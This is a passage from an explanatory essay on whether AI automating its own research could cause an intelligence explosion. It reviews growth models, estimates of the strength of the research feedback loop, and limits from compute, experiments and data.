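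Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to systems with several loops, where progress can accelerate even if each loop is too weak to cause this alone. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the results, and compare the total with 1. The illustrative loop in the first section had a strength of 0.4, which is too weak. But past discoveries also affect new ones directly, and if that second loop has a strength of 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

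### When AI can do only part of the work

Setting L equal to CA assumes that AI can do every part of research, but growth may explode without full automation. Jones considers an economy in which machines, bought out of growing output, perform a fraction of research tasks. If λ is 1, growth explodes once that fraction reaches β. If β is two-thirds, for example, automating two-thirds of the tasks is enough.

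He then notes that his result does not easily fit the historical record. Microscopes, computers and the internet have been automating research for a century, yet US growth has not sped up. Growth might have slowed without them, but he concludes that the account is incomplete. One explanation is that research tasks depend on each other, so growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", in Jones's words. The tasks left to people would then hold back the rest.

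Another problem is that CA treats quality as a kind of quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard equation enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The equation therefore implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and equally hard to believe of a million copies of a mediocre AI system.

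Tadepalli therefore splits A in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Both depend on the level of AI technology. A one-percent advance in technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. In the strictest case, where extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another, an explosion requires both of these:

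λη > β and λμ > β

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, η and μ must each exceed 0.8. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, the condition on μ is easier to meet.

The explosion fails if either one falls short. If efficiency rises sharply but AI can still do only 90 percent of tasks, the tenth left to people becomes the kind of slow step that Thorstad described. If AI keeps learning new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour stays fixed.

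In Tadepalli's model, growth can explode even though AI never fully automates research, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Measuring how fast that share is shrinking is easier than predicting when it will reach zero. However, the model still allows many low-effort attempts at a single task to substitute for one excellent attempt.

Ord also cautions that the equation containing CA describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since A stands for efficiency, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli, by contrast, objects that adding more copies may achieve very little if they all lack some skill that research needs.

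### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equations so far, the speed of improvement is a power of A. Power laws are convenient, but research doesn't have to follow one. Ord replaces A^r with f(A), which can be any rule that gives a speed for each level of capability.

Climbing a small step, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up all the steps from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

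T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If T is finite, there is a singularity. For f(A) = A^1.2 and a starting value of 1, the integral is 5, which matches the table. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, because every doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them. Mathematicians call this test the Osgood condition.

Some growth falls between these two cases, and no power law describes it. One example is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm and A starts at 2, because log 1 is zero and A would not grow from 1. The first doubling takes about eight months, the second five and the third three and a half. The doubling times keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no limit. A therefore eventually outpaces any exponential but does not reach infinity in any finite time.

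Although this curve has no singularity, A reaches about 27 million billion after four years. From the same starting point, the equation with r = 1.2 has reached only about 570,000 by then, but it goes to infinity about four months later.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows in proportion to the logarithm of A, because there are more colleagues to learn from. Kurzweil favoured the same equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the case is narrow, since even slight duplication or difficulty in finding ideas could bring growth back below exponential.

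More generally, his integral implies that early measurements can't establish that an explosion will happen, because the integral depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only a short stretch. An elasticity above 1 on that stretch is evidence that an explosion may be coming. But suppose capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. That pattern is faster than exponential, yet it could continue forever without a singularity.

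### Generation time

Differential equations also treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. But AI development happens in steps: a person or an AI system has to find a better method, train a model with it and put that model to work before the gain can help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it matters more for a singularity than how much each round achieves.

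If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose each round adds A² to A, starting from 1. The corresponding continuous equation goes to infinity after one year. With one round a year, A stays finite, growing from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million.

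A singularity requires each generation of the system to take less time than the last. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, the fourth 1.5 and so on. The series sums to 24 months, so infinitely many generations finish within two years and capability goes to infinity.

Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a singularity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Capability must also grow without limit, which is easy to achieve because adding the same small amount each generation is enough. The Zeno condition is harder to meet, because the total can be infinite even if the generation times shrink towards zero. For example, if the nth generation took 12/n months, the first five would take 12,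 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and the total would grow without limit.

The example of halving generations also shows why the Zeno condition is so hard to meet in practice. The tenth generation, including its training, would have to be finished in about 17 hours, whereas a large training run today can take three months.

If no generation can take less than 3 months, the first three still take 12, 6 and 3 months, and capability reaches eight times its starting level after 21 months. From then on it doubles every 3 months. This exponential growth has no singularity, but it can still be very rapid. Capability grows sixteenfold every year and passes a thousand times its starting level at month 42.

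Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a model good at research, and rewriting it repeatedly around the same model would soon stop helping. Better pretraining methods take months to produce results, and a new way of making chips can take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops considerably without bringing them anywhere near zero.

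In his sketch of what would follow, growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off when some limit on capability takes hold. Only the second phase is faster than exponential. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably".

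He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. That seems sensible, since generation times are fairly concrete and doubling times can't replace them. If each generation brings a bigger leap than the last, doubling times shrink towards zero even when every generation takes equally long.

### The criticality model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the problem as Yudkowsky did with Fermi's reactor, by asking whether a small gain leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round. His measure is a reproduction number:

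R = χa/σ

Here a is the size of the boost that better AI could give to the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

Burtsev's threshold is equivalent to the familiar one. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and if his three quantities stay constant, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. As in the AI version of Jones's equation, extra staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing the threshold. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a system has crossed the threshold, and a system that has only just crossed it may not visibly accelerate.

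Burtsev's model adds that, after the threshold, a small gain can grow by a factor of at most R per cycle, however much research a company does in that cycle. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow by at most 50 percent every half-year. This agrees with Ord's conclusion about generation time, although Burtsev reached it differently. If a line of research is running out of improvements, σ rises until R drops below 1, and the acceleration ends until someone finds a new line.

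Burtsev also applies the idea to several laboratories, which bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether one project could outrun the rest. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, so that neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, the pair has an R of 1.2, and the field as a whole accelerates even if no laboratory outruns the rest.

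In Burtsev's simulations, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. It takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years in a case where R never reaches 1, and less than six months in the strongest case. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths, and the levels that count as human and superhuman, to display different kinds of behaviour, so these numbers are not forecasts.

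### Size and speed

A singularity in an equation may not correspond to anything remarkable in the world. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks and then once in a thousand has improved tenfold on this measure. If it stops failing altogether, the measure becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99 to 100 percent overall. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

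If capability reaches a limit early, that limit matters more than whether r exceeds 1. Such a limit could come from the training data, the kind of chip or neural networks themselves, well before any final limit on intelligence is reached. Suppose A in the first table can't go above 10. With r = 1.2 it reaches 10 after about 22 months, and with exponential growth (r = 1) it takes less than six months longer.

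Speed depends on k as well as r. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous, though it wouldn't change the shape of the curve. The simple growth equation gives more extreme examples. With r = 0.8 and k = 20, progress is fizzling in the mathematical sense from the first day, yet A rises a thousandfold in nine months. The same rise takes 37 years with r = 1.2 and k = 0.1, even though A is then on course to reach infinity in finite time.

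## The strength of the feedback loop in AI research

In the equations above, AI progress speeds up by itself if better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Economists have measured how quickly ideas get harder to find in several industries, and more recently in software and AI.

### Moore's law and its eighteenfold workforce

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the progress of several technologies with the research effort behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad used this figure against Bostrom. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and elsewhere.

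The pattern counts against a takeoff because steady progress in these industries depended on a growing research workforce. If AI research is similar, a team of fixed size will make smaller and smaller percentage gains, even if equally capable machines replace its members.

But the workforce doesn't have to stay fixed once AI does the research. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, as in Yudkowsky's Intel example, and their number had doubled whenever the transistor count did, the workforce would have grown more than two-million-fold. An eighteenfold increase was enough to sustain the actual rate of doubling, so progress would have accelerated, at least until it had to wait for new factories.

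For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Jones's estimate from the previous section implies that each doubling of the stock of ideas takes eight times as much research as the one before. Growth would slow even if the number of researchers doubled with every doubling of ideas. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the argument about takeoff depends on how much harder they get.

### Returns to research in software

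The strength of the feedback loop depends on the returns to research, meaning the percentage gain in efficiency from 1 percent more cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. They are about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of estimating this number. The simplest, which Bloom and colleagues used, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This gives only a rough estimate, especially when progress comes in jumps. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed less and less computing power to play at a given level between 2013 and 2024, with a sudden drop in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore propose statistical models that allow for random noise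 and jumps.

Deciding what counts as research effort is a bigger problem. For chess, it could mean the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the first group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group makes the returns look poorer for the same progress. Researchers also use more computing power every year. An economist who counts only people will credit them with gains that came partly from bigger experiments, and will overestimate the returns.

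Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Since nobody believes that effort has no effect, this result means that the records are too poor to show how much it matters. Any precise-looking estimate for software therefore deserves suspicion.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, collects Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of software. The table also shows what each estimate would mean if AI did all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that every doubling of efficiency doubled the research workforce.

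| Software | Returns to research | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Satisfiability solvers (finding values that meet a set of logical conditions) | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

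Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it most resembles modern AI. Because four of the five estimates are above 1, they conclude that the feedback would probably be strong enough for an explosion. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because Epoch's range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling of efficiency after full automation took a month, which is at the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess, a thousandfold gain would take about three months at the top of the range and five months at the central estimate. It would take about two years at the bottom, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

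Eth and Davidson admit several weaknesses in the evidence. Epoch counted researchers without knowing whether their average quality had changed. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how efficiently it can run them. For large language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, which suggested returns at least as high as for image recognition. On the other hand, efficiency leaves out entirely new abilities, which they consider more important, so the true returns could also be higher.

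Davidson's later paper with Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how far such an explosion would go. The simulation runs a model many times with different random values for the uncertain quantities, including how much more efficient software could become before it reaches its limits. The range for that quantity came from interviews in which people guessed how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Critics on LessWrong called the range too narrow, and it was accepted in a reply on the paper's behalf that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should presumably also include more cases in which software soon reaches its limits.

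### A calibration for 2026

These estimates describe a world in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now, with people and AI working together. They multiply three numbers:

Strength of the loop = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1.

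One way to estimate the returns to AI research is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The leading companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips have each been growing about as fast, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year, and the ratio is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them, and assume that doubling training efficiency improves a model as much as doubling computing power. If better algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs, the true response on a fixed supply of chips is smaller.

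They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, how much research effort responds to capability, so they calculate the response needed for the loop to sustain itself. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15 percent.

With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. But each doubling also makes AI models about 4.5 points more capable. If every point adds about 15 percent to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it, which offsets the added difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research as a whole about 15 percent more productive.

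Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the companies are by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Since then, Anthropic's engineers have reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement raises research effort by slightly less than half. The next doubling needs twice as much effort, so each doubling takes roughly a third longer than the last. The strength of the loop is about 0.56.

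Most of the problems with the 9 percent figure suggest that it is too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think these engineers very likely did. An engineer's productivity also usually rises more than the whole laboratory's output, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The comparison is also inexact because the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

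The figure may instead be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when neither model was much use for research. If the first 8 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought all of it, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has data good enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do that unless the AI were becoming more useful.

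Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary burst of growth. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, better programming can at most double their speed. AI is likely to improve kernels and similar programs first, because gains in their speed are easy to check.

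In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the evidence for each possible obstacle less than overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That reading is fair, because the result is only about a factor of two below the threshold and depends on a survey.

### Why the estimates differ

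In September 2026, Ramez Naam, who proposed the square law, used the same model to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). This is more pessimistic than the estimate based on the fourfold uplift, which is that the loop would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

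The response of research effort to capability can account for the whole gap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate this response, using spending. Studies of earlier models imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same model. How much the extra copies help depends on how important AI labour is in research. A company's budget is a clue to that importance, because a sensible company spends more on the inputs that matter more. If running AI takes up 10 percent of the research budget, one ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The loop would then need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger, which matches Naam's range.

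No company has published that share, and it may be changing quickly. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold, so it must have started below 1 percent. If AI labour made up half of a company's research budget, and one point were worth 30 percent more copies, the loop would be roughly at the threshold. The spending method may therefore give a low figure today and a much higher one a year from now.

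The next table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 ECI points, efficiency tripling every year | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 0.28 |
| 1.4-fold uplift | 0.14 |
| AI labour at 10% of the research budget | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency growing tenfold a year | 1.2 |

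The two lower uplift figures come from a METR survey of technical workers, who said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. The growth rates in the last two rows are also published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The tenfold figure covers all of model development, including post-training, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining. If the Anthropic engineers' estimate and the tenfold figure are both right, the loop has already crossed the threshold. The survey responses, if accurate, would support Naam's position instead.

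Sceptics also expect a weak loop because the estimates of returns to research come from human teams, and extra copies of an AI system may add less than extra people, as Tadepalli objected. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) looked at experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. He found that more agents solve a batch of problems faster but only slightly raise the difficulty of the problems the group can solve, and that this second benefit may stop growing. If doubling the number of AI copies speeds up research by half as much as doubling a human team, the returns for image recognition fall from 1.4 to 0.7, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

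METR has some evidence on the strength of this feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing from spending beyond the first few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, though, and a better model might get much further before it stopped improving the speed.

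Estimates also depend on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour substitutes well for computing power in the basic version, but not in the version that concentrates on experiments at the scale of the leading models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI trace much of the disagreement among experts to this uncertainty and to uncertainty about how quickly new algorithms become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign extra researchers to some of its teams and extra computing power to others, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers what they would expect.

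### What rising costs can prove

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They concluded from an economic model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam similarly argues that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the present pace.

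Similar doubts arose in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If so, much of the acceleration may come from the additional computing power rather than from the feedback loop.

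Rising costs are good evidence that progress has not become easy. They are weaker evidence about the threshold, because the cost of each doubling also rose in the chip industry, where the returns to research were about 5. The trend in costs also depends on the unit of progress. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that, with unchanged algorithms, each ECI point takes about 17 percent more training compute than the one before. The compute needed per point would therefore grow exponentially even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that it is often unclear whether to measure progress by a score, its logarithm or its exponential.

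A sceptic therefore has to show that the research needed for a fixed percentage gain in efficiency is rising faster than the contribution of better AI to research. Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison, but the data it requires on how much AI contributes are missing.

### Patel's replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects superintelligence by 2030. In an essay arguing this, he estimated that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by working about ten times as fast and never stopping. But if doubling the labour raises the pace of research by 41 percent, as in the earlier example of duplicated work, 50 times the labour makes research only about seven times as fast.

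Patel (2026) addressed criticisms of the essay on November 24, 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader said that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI systems are still worse than people at most things, and said he had long argued that their poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. But he thinks AI research is an exception, as mathematics was, because computers can check many of the results in both fields, which lets developers give AI systems a huge amount of practice. He expects AI that is unusually good at research to bring as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

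Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that an AI system can raise without cheating, and mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel answered that good measures already exist. In pretraining, developers check how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, and improving that score is the purpose of pretraining. He also suggested testing how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how soon a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

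He added that methods that raise one score often help elsewhere. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from research on translation. Developers first tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming. The method later proved useful in many other areas.

This is a good reply to the claim that progress in AI research would stay confined to AI research, and it gives a reason to expect each ECI point to help research more in future. It is less convincing on Wu's main point. Pretraining scores are hard to cheat on, but the other tests he lists are slower or easier to train for, and nobody knows how well they track the abilities that research needs. Good measures also don't stop ideas from getting harder to find. Patel himself attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to finding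 many easy results through enormous persistence, and he expects the same in AI research. That would produce rapid gains at first, but the METR test with NanoGPT shows how such gains can run out.

Patel also addressed the objection that much of AI's progress comes from better data, which AI cannot simply think up. He had paid for an experiment on this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 in computing. They compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years, and found that better data contributed more to the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Patel argued that this is ordinary AI research that requires no expertise in other subjects, so AI could take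 it over.

The experiment suggests that data is more a product of research than a fixed supply. It is less clear whether better data could sustain a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives only a one-time boost, because little is left to gain once developers have removed the bad text. They are more hopeful about the tasks and practice environments that developers use in post-training, since AI can help build those. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these tasks and environments as exist today.

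## Computing power, experiments and data as limits on research

Automated engineers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. A company that gained a million AI researchers overnight would have the same chips, queue of training runs and stock of human writing to train on as the day before. Engineers often raise this objection to a hard takeoff, and some proponents take it seriously. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who thinks a software-driven explosion is plausible, calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to it.

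### One slow task

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied how automating invention would affect economic growth. According to New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website about research on innovation, they found that growth explodes only if machines can do every essential task. If people still have to do some of the tasks, and those tasks matter enough, growth stays steady.

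The website illustrates full automation with an imaginary economy. Each step up in technology is twice as hard as the last, but it lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes a century, the next ones take 20 years, 4 years and less than one year. But if ten years of every step consist of building and testing, which robots cannot speed up, the steps take 100, 28, 14 and 11 years, and no step takes less than ten.

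In a later example by Charles Jones, automating two-thirds of research tasks was enough for an explosion. The example assumes that extra work on some tasks can largely make up for too little work on others, whereas the 2017 result applies when it can't.

The same arithmetic applies to a single research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 thinking, writing code and analysing results, and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI does the 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times faster. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if the work takes no time, the 10 days of waiting remain, so the project is at most ten times faster.

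The limit depends heavily on the share of slow work. If experiments take up 10 percent of the project's time, the limit is a tenfold speedup, and if they take up 1 percent, it is a hundredfold speedup. The calculation also assumes that the project needs the same experiments however well the researchers think. If better planning makes half of them unnecessary, the tenfold limit rises to twentyfold. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far thinking can replace experiments.

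### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as buses can replace trains for many journeys. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. For example, a bicycle factory has no use for more wheels once every frame has its wheels.

Most pairs of inputs fall in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise their computing power per researcher when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to computing power. Labour and computing power are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0 they behave like frames and wheels.

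If research labour and computing power are complements, a fixed amount of computing power limits how much extra researchers can achieve. In an example from Davidson's note, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about thirtyfold. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would lower that ceiling to a factor of two. A thirtyfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into four months, so labour and computing power can be complements without ruling out a hard takeoff.

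Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They gathered figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, giving them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying a great deal more computing power per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other.

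In their basic model it does, with an elasticity of 2.58. The usual condition for an explosion then applies.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grew, each experiment used more computing power, and its cost rose faster than wages even though chips became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, more thinking would bring no progress without more large experiments. An explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

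In the case between these two, where the elasticity is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight in research. Growth accelerated in the earlier example, where λ was 0.5 and β was 0.4. If labour accounts for half of research effort and computing power for the other half, λ in effect falls to 0.25 and growth slows down.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate from the first section, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the result. But the true ratio probably changed over time, which could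 make the second estimate badly wrong, because the number of large experiments a company can run depends directly on it.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but a value below 1 would reverse the conclusion.

Other evidence also suggests that large experiments matter. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team reports that researchers could not have developed the largest advances on small models and then scaled them up. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Some ideas also work only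 with larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time because it was too weak to benefit.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Even if researchers could do all their experiments on small models, the resulting improvements might help only large ones. This would affect most estimates of the feedback loop, because they rely on past growth in algorithmic efficiency, which occurred while companies were using more training compute every year.

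Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard measurement in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. The computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. To separate better algorithms from bigger models, they fitted an equation in which prediction errors fall as a model gets larger and trains on more text, and each unit of size and text could count for more each year.

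Ho and colleagues' equation gives the same yearly improvement at every scale. They also tried versions in which the benefit of extra size could change over time or between designs. These fitted the data almost as well, so historical records alone were not enough to determine how much the gains depended on scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most saved little. On a small model, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

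The gains were much larger at greater scale. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend continued up to the largest training runs of 2023, an early version of the transformer alone would reduce the computing power needed 352-fold. Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, would add a further 3.7-fold saving.

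In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, or almost 12 doublings. About ten of those doublings came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

A single invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but companies train larger transformers every year. A researcher who compares each year's model with an old LSTM will measure a bigger saving in computing power each time. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

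The two studies have very different implications if computing power stops growing. Efficiency could keep doubling every eight months if the gains depend only on continued research, as Ho and colleagues' equation allows, but progress would slow sharply if most gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate the difference. With training compute fixed at a fairly low level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that slower progress came from the transformer, and it may be a long time before another invention improves efficiency as much.

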